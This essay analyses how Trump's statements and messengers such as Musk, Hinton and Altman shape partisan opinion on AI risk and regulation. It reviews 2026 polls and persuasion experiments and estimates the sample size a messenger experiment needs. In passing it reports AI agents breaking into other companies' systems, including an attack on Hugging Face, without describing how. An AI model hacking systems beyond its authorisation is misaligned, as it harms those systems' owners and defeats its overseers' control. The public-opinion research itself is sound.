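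Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications. When a reporter asked that day who would be accountable if AI agents committed a crime, Trump interrupted to say, "It's not AI, it's S.I.", according to The Daily Beast's *Angry Trump Cuts Off Female Reporter to Go On Crackpot Rant*.

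The new name makes public opinion harder to study. Bannon and Hinton signed a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence in the older, narrower sense. A Republican who has picked up the president's usage may now think such a ban would cover all AI, or something Trump is proud of. Pollsters who want to compare new answers with old ones will have to define the word in the question.

Trump also announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six large technology companies that day. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as intended. They also promised to work to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems. Trump called the accord "almost like a constitution" and "a form of protection", and said he was considering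 a ten-person board to police AI safety. Musk and Amodei were among the executives standing with him.

This is the closest Trump has come to telling his supporters that AI needs safeguards. But in the same appearance he promoted the rapid construction of data centres. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that by 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on safety. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December that the six companies would set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

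Trump has therefore consistently signalled to Republicans that they should favour fast AI development and oppose China, but his signals on rules have varied. Both Republicans who want companies to submit to safety checks and those who think the whole subject is a hoax can quote him.

### How far Republicans followed Trump in 2017

Most Republicans are conservative, so it is usually hard to tell whether they hold a view because of their party or their principles. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, Barber and Pope (2018) used Trump to help separate the two. He had taken both liberal and conservative positions on the same issues at different times, so the researchers could truthfully attribute either one to him.

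In January 2017, as Trump took office, the political scientists Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope asked Americans about ten policies, such as raising the minimum wage. They told some respondents that Trump supported the liberal position and others that he supported the conservative one. They told a control group nothing about him. People who were conservatives first and Republicans second should have accepted his conservative positions and rejected his liberal ones.

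Many Republicans followed Trump whether he took a liberal or a conservative position. Jeremy Pope told the news site Vox in 2018 that hearing of a liberal position from Trump made Republicans, on average, about 15 percentage points more likely to support it. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to follow him. Self-described conservatives were also among the most likely, so Barber and Pope doubt how much that label means.

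Nicholson's experiments in 2008 found that leaders did not persuade their own side. Trump's liberal positions may have been more persuasive because they were surprising, the condition that Afrouzi and colleagues identified. Republicans who read that Trump wanted a higher minimum wage learned something new.

A Trump endorsement of strict AI safety rules would be surprising, and Barber and Pope's results suggest that many Republicans would accept it. His usual enthusiasm for AI should have less effect on people who already know he supports it.

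The 15-point figure probably overstates the effect of a remark by Trump about AI. Everyone in the treated groups read his position, saw no argument against it, and answered a few seconds later. Outside an experiment, people who know little about politics are the least likely to hear what he said. But Trump can repeat a cue for years, which an experiment cannot reproduce.

### When arguments contradict the leader

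Republicans who follow Trump could still be open to evidence that contradicts him, or their loyalty could stop them from listening to it. If their loyalty does stop them, people warning about AI would gain little by addressing Republicans until Trump changed his mind.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this with 24 policy issues and 48 short messages. In September 2021 they surveyed more than 5,000 Americans, all either Republicans who had voted for Trump or Democrats who had voted for Biden. Each respondent gave an opinion on five of the issues. Before answering, they saw their party leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither.

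One message for Trump voters argued against waterboarding, which Trump had endorsed for suspected terrorists. It cited a 2014 Senate report that found such techniques rarely produced reliable intelligence, and argued that America was better than that. Only some respondents saw a reminder of Trump's view before reading the message.

The design allows two measurements of the same argument:

effect without the leader = (opinion after the argument alone) − (opinion after neither)

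effect against the leader = (opinion after both) − (opinion after the leader's position alone)

If loyalty made people stop listening, an argument would persuade them less when they knew their leader's position. The researchers found no evidence of this across the issues or in different demographic groups. Learning the leader's position did change opinions, often by more than the argument did, but people still took the argument into account separately. Rand and Tappin, writing for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, admit that arguments may change minds "only a little bit at a time". Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reanalysed the data and got the same results.

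To use invented figures, suppose that 50% of Republicans are worried about losing control of AI. A scientist's warning alone would raise this to 56%, and hearing Trump call the danger a hoax would lower it to 40%. If the two effects are independent, 46% of Republicans who hear both would be worried. A pollster would report that concern had fallen by 4 points and might call the warning a failure, but without the warning it would have fallen by 10.

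In both studies, partisans follow their leader. Barber and Pope measure how far Republicans move toward their leader's position when they hear nothing else, and Tappin and colleagues show that they remain open to other arguments when they hear them. Neither study supports the idea that Trump's opinion of AI alone determines what his voters think of it.

The second study's findings may not apply to AI. The leaders' positions in the study came without reasons, while Trump tells Republicans that a slowdown would let China overtake America. Many of the issues, such as the death penalty and tariffs, were also familiar. People have thought less about AI, so both the president's view and a scientist's argument might affect them more.

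Trump's ties to the technology industry could weaken his influence on Republicans' views of AI. In three experiments, Robison's *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times* found that people followed their party much less when they learned that lobbyists and campaign donors had influenced its position. The Straits Times reports that people who run or invest in AI companies gave MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump political committee, some of its biggest individual donations in 2025. Trump also announced the accord with technology billionaires standing behind him. Bannon blames technology companies for the president's reluctance to regulate, which also suggests to Republicans that the industry influenced his position.

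### What Republicans think about AI

Three polling organisations published results by party in 2026 that help to test Trump's influence. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives results from spring and summer. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compares February 2026 with 2024, when Biden was president. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from late September, which has no earlier figure for comparison.

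| Share who agree | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg, spring to summer 2026) | 53% → 58% | 77% → 80% |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg, spring to summer 2026) | 39% → 54% | 57% → 69% |
| Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively (Pew, 2024 to 2026) | 70% → 61% | 54% → 74% |
| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly (Pew, 2024 to 2026) | 60% → 53% | 59% → 65% |
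| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 54% | 76% |

Most Republicans wanted more regulation than they were getting, even with their own party in power. Only 9% said in the summer that the government had done too much. It is less certain that their demand for rules grew. Annenberg interviewed 510 Republicans in the spring and 515 in the summer, and reports a design effect of 1.67, which means that weighting the sample to match the population made its estimates less precise. The margin of error on the change is:

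1.96 × √[1.67 × (0.53 × 0.47 ÷ 510 + 0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 515)] ≈ 0.08

The margin of error is 8 points, so a rise of 5 points is well within sampling error. This calculation treats the two samples as separate, but Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people twice, which makes a change easier to detect. When Annenberg compared each person's two answers for the public as a whole, the margin on this question fell by about a fifth. The same reduction among Republicans would leave a margin of about 6 points, and the rise would still not be statistically significant.

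The figures are nevertheless poor evidence that Trump talked Republicans out of supporting regulation in those months. The measured rise of 5 points is hard to reconcile with a large fall. The summer interviews also began two weeks after he signed the order on pre-release reviews. Republicans influenced by that order might have come to favour oversight more, or might have decided that the government was now doing enough.

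Republican opposition to building data centres locally rose by 15 points, nearly twice the margin of error of about 8, even though Trump had been promoting these projects since the week he took office. But people may oppose a data centre nearby because of its effect on their electricity bills and still be glad for the country to have more of them. The result shows that a president's enthusiasm has limited influence when people expect a project to affect them directly. It is little evidence of how Republicans view the risk of human extinction from AI.

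### Trust changed with the president

Pew's results look much more partisan. In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to doubt the government's ability to regulate AI. By 2026, Democrats were 13 points more likely to doubt it. Doubt rose 20 points among Democrats and fell 9 among Republicans, so opposition to Trump seems to have mattered more than loyalty to him, as in Nicholson's experiments.

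Trump could have caused this large change in confidence without saying anything about AI. Americans' trust in the federal government regularly rises when their party wins the presidency and falls when it loses. Some respondents probably answered a question about AI regulation based on their view of the Trump administration, so the change may have very little to do with what anyone thinks about the technology.

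Answers about the companies are more informative than answers about the government, which changed hands in January 2025. Republicans and Democrats were equally doubtful of the companies in 2024. Two years later, Democrats were 12 points more doubtful than Republicans, because doubt had risen among Democrats and fallen among Republicans by similar amounts. The Harris poll found a similar change in OpenAI's reputation. Trump's friendship with AI executives is a plausible cause. Republicans may also have liked the companies' investment in America, and Democrats may have worried about jobs, whoever was president.

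Even so, most Republicans had little confidence in either the government or the companies. The level of confidence depends on the wording of the question, since a majority of Republicans expressed at least some trust in 2025 when Pew asked about the United States rather than its government. The change in answers to an identically worded question is therefore better evidence than either figure alone.

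### Speed and control

An AP-NORC poll found that 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. The poll ran from 24 to 28 September, about two weeks after Trump's attacks on people who wanted a slowdown and just before the accord. If about 750 of the 2,140 respondents were Republicans, the margin of error would be roughly 5 points, so the true share could be just under half. Either way, many of Trump's supporters disagreed with him on the subject he had been most consistent about.

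Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about eight in ten adults said the government should give high priority to keeping AI under human control, and Republicans and Democrats were also about equally likely to say so. Republicans were closer to Trump on other priorities, attaching more importance than Democrats to economic growth and competition with China. It seems that Republicans accepted his reasons for developing AI, but not all of them accepted his conclusion that nobody should slow it down.

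Only 31% of adults approved of how Trump was handling AI. If about two-fifths of adults are Republicans, at least a fifth of Republicans did not approve, even in the unlikely case that everyone who approved was a Republican. Barber and Pope found that people who approve of Trump are among the most likely to follow him, so his influence on Republican views of AI may be weaker than his general popularity in the party suggests. Only about half of Republicans said their party would handle AI better than the Democrats, and roughly three in ten trusted neither party on the issue.

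On this evidence, Trump appears to influence Republicans' confidence in the government and in AI companies, but not their demand for rules or their sense that AI is moving too fast. This makes sense because questions about confidence involve judging Trump's administration and the executives who appear with him. Questions about rules and speed are more about the technology, so voters can answer them without thinking of him.

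A Republican can support AI regulation and still be loyal to Trump. Those who trust his government have less to fear from giving it power over AI companies, and could support regulation for that reason. Those who believe Trump's claim that a strong, smart leader is the best guardrail might well want that leader to have more authority.

Majority support for regulation also doesn't prove that Trump had no effect on Republican views. Perhaps 70% of Republicans would have wanted more regulation if he had spent two years warning about AI. The parties differed by 22 points on both regulation and speed, and his cues could explain some of each gap. So could Republicans' general dislike of regulation and Democrats' readiness to say that a Trump government has done too little on most issues. It is similarly unclear whether his cues explain YouGov's finding that liberals' fear of extinction rose while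 conservatives' stayed flat.

### Separating Trump from events

Trump usually talks about AI in response to events, which makes the effect of his statements on Republican opinion hard to isolate. He dismissed the danger in September 2026 just after Amodei had called for a slowdown, and while the public was learning that AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. A poll taken the following week would have reflected reactions to all three. The effect of the accord is also hard to isolate, because he announced it, the new name and his renewed support for data centres within a few hours.

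Barber and Pope's method would work well here because Trump has again taken both sides. Researchers could truthfully tell one group of Republicans that he called fears about AI a hoax, and another that he signed a safety accord and described it as protection. A third group would read nothing about him. All three would then say how dangerous they think AI is, whether they want binding rules, and how much they trust the companies. Since all three groups would have lived through the same events, any differences between them would come from what they read about Trump.

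If the first group wanted fewer rules than the third and the second group wanted more, Republican support for regulation would depend on which of Trump's remarks people had heard most recently. If all three groups gave the same answers, the poll majorities would look more stable. If only trust in the companies changed, that would match the pattern in the polls. Giving half of each group a scientist's warning would also show whether Tappin and colleagues' result holds for AI.

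An experiment can measure a cue's effect, but not how many people the cue has reached. To find that out, pollsters would need to ask Republicans what they think Trump's position on AI is, as they would for Musk's. They would also need to interview the same people before and after Trump says something new. Annenberg already has a panel that could do this, which kept 93% of its respondents between the spring and the summer. However, people who notice Trump's statements follow the news more closely than others, so they also hear more of the other news about AI.

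The White House has promised minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by 31 January 2027. If Republicans then become less likely to say the government has done too little, they may be following Trump, or they may have wanted standards and be pleased to get some. A pollster could distinguish between these explanations by describing the standards to some respondents without mentioning who issued them.

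## Experiments that vary who delivers an AI warning

No published study seems to have compared an AI warning attributed to Musk, Hinton or Altman with the same warning unsigned and reported the results by party, though several studies have done part of this.

### The Engagious focus groups

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes the most direct attempt to test AI executives' names with both conservatives and liberals. The focus groups ran in two rounds, on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down while they listen to a script, so researchers can see how well they respond to each sentence.

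The script made a case for AI safety rules. The researchers planned to start with things people already disliked about AI, use the credibility this earned to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. In the first round, the reason they gave participants to worry about catastrophe was that Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run companies that make AI, had warned about it. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

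Between the rounds, the full story of the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents came out. Engagious replaced the three names in the script with a simple account of the incident, and reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They started to mention *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*, and what had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

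First-round participants supported all six of the policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The policies included government testing of AI systems, mandatory incident reporting and a switch to turn a system off in a crisis. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently. An experiment that measured only support for such policies could miss a messenger effect, because most people might already support them before hearing from any messenger.

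### What changed between the two rounds

Neither round included the same argument without the three executives' names, so the results don't show whether conservatives distrust the executives or would have rejected the argument from anybody. Conservatives were already less worried than liberals about extinction in YouGov's September poll, which named no speaker.

The evidence also differed between the two rounds, since participants heard in July that important people were worried and in August about an actual incident. The message alone could therefore explain the improvement, whoever delivered it. Musk had been warning about AI for twelve years, while the incident was new to most participants and so, in Afrouzi and colleagues' terms, had the advantage of surprise.

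Engagious also replaced the script's claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. The original claim had failed because users did not think it was happening to them. The new one scored much better, especially with liberals. The new script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction and Hollywood. Either change could have made listeners more receptive to what followed.

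Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts. People who came in July heard one, and people who came in August heard the other, after at least two more weeks of news about AI. Engagious does not give the sizes of the groups, but a focus group usually has around ten members, so one person's change of mind can shift the result by about ten percentage points. Focus groups can show why an argument annoys people, which is mostly what Engagious used them for, but they are a poor way to measure how many people it persuades.

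Conservatives were unmoved even though the list included Musk, whom most Republicans had viewed favourably in 2025. If admirers simply adopted his opinions, his name should have made them more worried. But the script presented the three men together, so the result can't isolate the effect of Musk's name. Suppose his name alone would have made conservatives 4 points more worried, and Altman's and Amodei's would each have made them 2 points less worried. If those effects add up, the result would be the same as if conservatives had ignored all three names. Musk had also told The Economist that month that people should enjoy the ride, so anyone who had followed him recently might have found it odd to hear him cited as a reason for alarm.

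Engagious also tested a script that promised great advances in health, food production and the economy. Participants did not believe many of its claims, so conservatives were not simply siding with the optimists.

### Scientists, journalists and political elites

*How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, by the political scientists Tamar Mitts and Shir Raviv (2024), seems closest to the study needed here. It describes a preregistered experiment, meaning one planned before the data were collected, in a representative American survey. Mitts and Raviv randomly varied both the content and the source of a media message, then measured support for regulating AI with questions and with something closer to behaviour.

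The messages covered racial bias in automated decisions, job losses, and the social effects of language models, but not extinction. The abstract gives no results, either overall or by party. A list of publications by Mitts (2025) still described the study as a working paper in July 2025, and no full version seems to have appeared since.

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports results from 2,142 Americans, randomly divided into five groups of about 430. One group read nothing. Two read that AI could sharply reduce the energy buildings use, and two read that AI's demand for electricity could rival that of whole countries. Within each pair, one version cited a scientific study or a scientist's analysis and the other cited a news article. Participants then answered questions on scales from −100 to +100.

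| Change compared with people who read nothing | Scientific source | News article |
|---|---|---|
| Positive text: belief that AI will help the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative text: belief that AI will help the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |
| Negative text: expected effect of AI on humanity | −10.1 | −10.9 |
| Positive text: support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −2.5 | −6.0 |
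| Negative text: support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | +7.6 | +3.3 |

The text's content strongly affected beliefs about the environment, while its source had almost no effect. There is also no clear evidence that the source affected support for regulation. The negative text significantly raised support for stricter rules when it cited a scientist but not when it cited a news article, but those two effects differ by only 4.3 points, with a margin of error of more than 6. People comparing messengers often mistakenly assume that a significant effect must differ from a non-significant one.

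The source made a significant difference in one of 28 comparisons (14 outcomes for each of two texts). The positive text increased people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge by 9 points more when it cited scientists. Chance would produce one or two significant results in that many comparisons, so this one is probably due to chance. Brodeur and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hafner, Elmes and Read on heating choices, in which the messenger also made no difference but the framing of the message did.

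Musk's name could still make a difference. The two versions differed by only a few words and gave identical figures, and a reader could easily assume that the journalist had got those figures from a scientist. Neither version named a person or suggested a party. Brodeur and colleagues report no results by party, so their study doesn't estimate the partisan messenger gap. Their finding is best read as evidence about non-political messengers, for whom the gap should be small anyway.

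### Altman beside Trump, or beside Pelosi

One later experiment did name Altman and give him a party affiliation. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether people resist ChatGPT when they think it favours the other side. In December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued against that belief over three rounds of conversation.

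Before the conversation, a control group saw a blank screen. Another group read that AI models can have biases, but not which side those biases favour. A third read that ChatGPT had learned from sources skewed towards the opposing party. A fourth read this too, along with information about Altman's possible political ties, and saw a photograph of him with Trump if they were Democrats or with Nancy Pelosi if they were Republicans.

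ChatGPT reduced agreement with the mistaken belief by 1.20 points on a five-point scale in the control group, but by only 0.86 in the group that saw Altman's photograph. The out-party cue made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive, with a 95% confidence interval of 16% to 40%. In the control group, 34% of people completely abandoned their belief, compared with 22% of those who saw the photograph. The loss of persuasiveness was somewhat larger among Democrats, but the difference between the parties was not statistically significant.

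Altman may have contributed little to this change. In the third group, which read about the skewed sources but not about him, the change was 0.93 points. Adding his political ties and photograph therefore made a difference of only 0.07 points, and the standard errors imply a margin of error of about 0.17 points. The details about Altman may have added little because participants had already read that ChatGPT was biased against their party.

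In the transcripts, people who saw the strongest cue resisted by writing and arguing more than the control group, rather than by losing interest or dismissing what ChatGPT said. If people react the same way to AI warnings, a Democrat who hears one from Musk may spend more effort looking for its flaws than she would if it came from Hinton. But this is an extrapolation, because the conversations were about economics and the speaker was a chatbot. DiGiuseppe and Robison show that a cue about the other party can weaken persuasion, which is half of what an AI warning experiment would need to establish.

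### Other near misses

Some studies tested suitable statements about AI but left out a comparison needed to measure the speaker's effect. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group. They showed people statements about AI by Altman, David Sacks, the investor Marc Andreessen, Senator Josh Hawley and Pope Leo XIV, but removed the names so that opinions of the speakers would not bias the answers. They did not test a version with the names included. Sixty percent agreed with the Pope's call for AI builders to cultivate moral discernment, and 44% agreed with Hawley's claim that AI works against the working man. Fewer agreed with Altman's optimism about scientific progress (38%) or Andreessen's view that developing AI is a moral obligation (32%).

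That is a good measure of how people respond to the five messages. If the researchers had shown a random half of the sample the same statements with the names attached, they would also have measured how each messenger affects the response. The comparison would have been especially useful for Hawley, because a Democrat who agreed with his statement might have changed her mind on learning that a conservative Republican wrote it.

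The same survey did randomly vary a party label. Toscano and Stone asked whether people would be more or less likely to vote for a local Democratic or Republican candidate who took a particular position on AI. Trump voters favoured Republicans who would make AI companies liable for harm to children, and Harris voters favoured Democrats who would. A messenger experiment would have to measure how a politician affects opinions of a position, but this question measured the reverse.

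Two other experiments changed the author and the argument together. One of them, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gave AI experts randomly chosen passages to read. The passages were by Stuart Russell on losing control of AI, the computer scientist Bill Joy on several dangerous technologies, and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner on the near future, along with a WIRED article that did not mention extinction. If Russell's readers became more worried than Joy's, the cause could have been either Russell's reputation or his reasoning.

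Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, tested four texts on 100 Americans, 20 of them friends and family. One text relied on experts' opinions and listed Musk among the signatories of the 2023 pause letter, while the others explained the danger through arguments, an analogy or a story. On a scale from −1 (less concerned) to 3 (much more concerned), readers of the expert text reported an average shift of 1.52. The story, about people gradually losing control of AI, produced the largest shift, 1.88. With 25 people per text, the differences were not statistically significant. Wilson also had no control group that read an unrelated text. The results rely on people's own reports of how far the text had changed their minds, and Cohen's students showed that people are bad at judging this.

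The subject of a warning can also matter. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that extinction was the least effective theme in every demographic group, while jobs and children were the most effective. A messenger experiment that gave Musk a text about extinction and Sanders one about jobs would make Sanders look more persuasive than he is.

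### How many people a decisive test needs

The smallest useful design has four groups: Republicans and Democrats who read a warning with the speaker's name, and Republicans and Democrats who read it unsigned. With n people in each group and opinion about evenly split, the standard error of the partisan messenger gap is:

√(4 × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ n) = 1 ÷ √n

A result is statistically significant at the usual level when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. But the measured gap will fall below the true one about half the time, so a true gap of exactly 1.96 standard errors would be significant in only half of experiments. To find it in 80% of them, which is the usual target and is called 80% power, the true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. For a gap of 7 percentage points:

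0.07 = 2.8 ÷ √n, so √n = 40 and n = 1,600

Four groups of 1,600 make 6,400 people.

The figure is so large because the test compares two effects. Brodeur and colleagues calculated that they needed 394 people in each of two groups to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split. By the same method, detecting a 7-point effect of a name within one party would take about 800 people in each group, or 1,600 in total. Comparing that effect with the one in the other party doubles both the number of groups and the number of people needed in each, so it takes four times as many people.

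| Design, with 80% power | Groups | People |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker, true gap of 7 points | 4 | 6,400 |
| The same, with groups that read no warning | 6 | 9,600 |
| Three speakers tested separately against one unsigned warning | 8 | 12,800 |
| One speaker, true gap of 3.5 points | 4 | 25,600 |

A seven-point gap may be optimistic, because it would mean that one name divides the parties by about as much as Battiston and colleagues' whole pessimistic statement moved the average person. Trump's name has shifted Republicans' views by more than that on other policies, but Hinton's might have a much smaller effect.

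Most existing studies could not have found such a gap. If each group in Brodeur and colleagues' study had been split evenly between Republicans and Democrats, with about 215 of each, the study would have had 80% power only for gaps of around 19 points or more on a yes-or-no question. Bottan and Preuss (2026), in *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, registered a newer trial that planned to show 1,500 people videos about technology and work. It names no speaker, and it would be too small to detect the gap even if it did.

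Money is probably not the main obstacle. Brodeur and colleagues paid each participant 75 cents and allowed for losing 15% of them to inattention and other problems. On the same terms, researchers would need to recruit about 7,500 people to end up with 6,400, which would cost about $5,600 before the survey company's fees. It might be harder to find 3,200 attentive Republicans.

Researchers can also reduce the sample they need by asking people about AI risk before the warning as well as after it. This can remove much of the variation unrelated to the speaker. When the two sets of answers have a correlation of 0.7, the required sample falls by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51), to around 3,300. However, people who have just stated an opinion may repeat it to seem consistent.

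The choice of question also affects how much a speaker can change the answers. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked whether AI is risky for society, 84% of Republicans and 85% of Democrats said it was at least somewhat risky. Even a perfectly persuasive speaker could raise those figures by only about 15 points. A question that divides people more evenly, such as whether Congress should ban superintelligence until it is proven safe, leaves more room for a speaker to move opinion in either direction.

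The warning also has to be one that the speaker has endorsed. Joint statements let researchers truthfully attach different names to the same text. Hinton, Bannon and Susan Rice signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. Musk signed the 2023 pause letter, and so did Andrew Yang, a former Democratic presidential candidate. Researchers could tell one group that Musk had signed the letter and another that Yang had, as long as they gave its date, since Musk has stopped asking for a halt.

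### People who have already heard the warning

An experiment on Musk cannot measure participants' first reaction to him, because many of them have been hearing about him for years. In a survey by the Program for Public Consultation (2025), 73% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats said they had read or heard at least some news about recent developments in AI. Some must have come across his warnings. If those warnings changed their minds in 2023, the change already exists in every group, including the one that reads an unsigned text.

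Some invented figures show how this shrinks the result. Suppose that learning of Musk's fears makes a Republican 10 points more likely to believe in the danger, but only the first time, and that 60% of Republicans already know. Naming him in an experiment then affects only the other 40%, and the average effect is:

0.4 × 10 = 4 points

If prior knowledge reduced the partisan gap in the same proportion, a 7-point gap would shrink to 2.8 points. The number of people needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so it would rise from 6,400 to 40,000.

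The smaller figure, 4 points, is the right one for a campaigner deciding whether to put Musk in an advertisement next month, because it measures what his name would add now. Measuring how much Musk has influenced Republicans since 2014 requires the effect on people who had never heard his view, and hardly any survey can find enough of them. A null result could mean that nobody cares what he thinks, or that everyone who cares already knows his view.

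DiGiuseppe and Robison worried about the same problem, since conservative media had been calling AI "woke" for some time. Republicans in their control group were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. The cue still raised suspicion in both parties, to similar levels, so earlier exposure had not eliminated its effect. But many people in the control group did not yet have a strong opinion about ChatGPT's politics, while few people now lack one about Musk's.

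Amodei would be easier to study, because half of Americans did not know who he was in April 2026. An experiment could introduce him to some people as the head of an AI company and to others as the head of an AI company that the Trump administration had blacklisted. This would measure how a political reputation forms, but it would show little about speakers who already have one. For better-known speakers, researchers could separately analyze participants who are mistaken about the speaker's view, since a Republican who thinks Hinton is relaxed about the danger would still learn something from seeing his name on a warning.

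### One reading against years of news

Most people would scroll past an AI warning if they weren't being paid to read it in a survey. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports two tests that suggest how much this can matter. In one, an AI assistant openly argued against survey participants' views on a universal basic income in a single conversation, and moved those views by 0.36 standard deviations. In the other, a field experiment, eight weeks of covert persuasion had little effect, even though the researchers tried hard to get people to see the arguments. The tests differ in more than their setting, since people knew what the first conversation was about, but the contrast is a reason not to treat a survey result as a forecast of what would happen outside the survey.

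People's stated intentions are also a poor guide to their actions. Almost 43% of Battiston and colleagues' respondents said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but about 3% signed when they could click through to the real one. A Republican who tells a pollster that Musk has convinced her may likewise do nothing about it.

These results suggest that experiments exaggerate a messenger's influence, but experiments that show a message only once could understate it. For *Valuing Free Speech*, an Oxford master's thesis, Berry showed 3,181 Americans invented tweets in which Democratic or Republican Senate leaders supported or opposed limits on speech. The tweets had no consistent effect on respondents from either party. Berry argues that a single post is a weak cue and that the same leaders might change opinions by repeating their position over time.

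A longer experiment could test this. Researchers could send volunteers a short AI warning every week for six months, include a speaker's name for a random half of them, and question everyone a month after the last warning. If a third dropped out, the researchers would need to start with 9,600 volunteers to finish with 6,400. Both halves would still hear from Musk elsewhere, so the experiment would measure only the effect of six months of extra exposure to his name.
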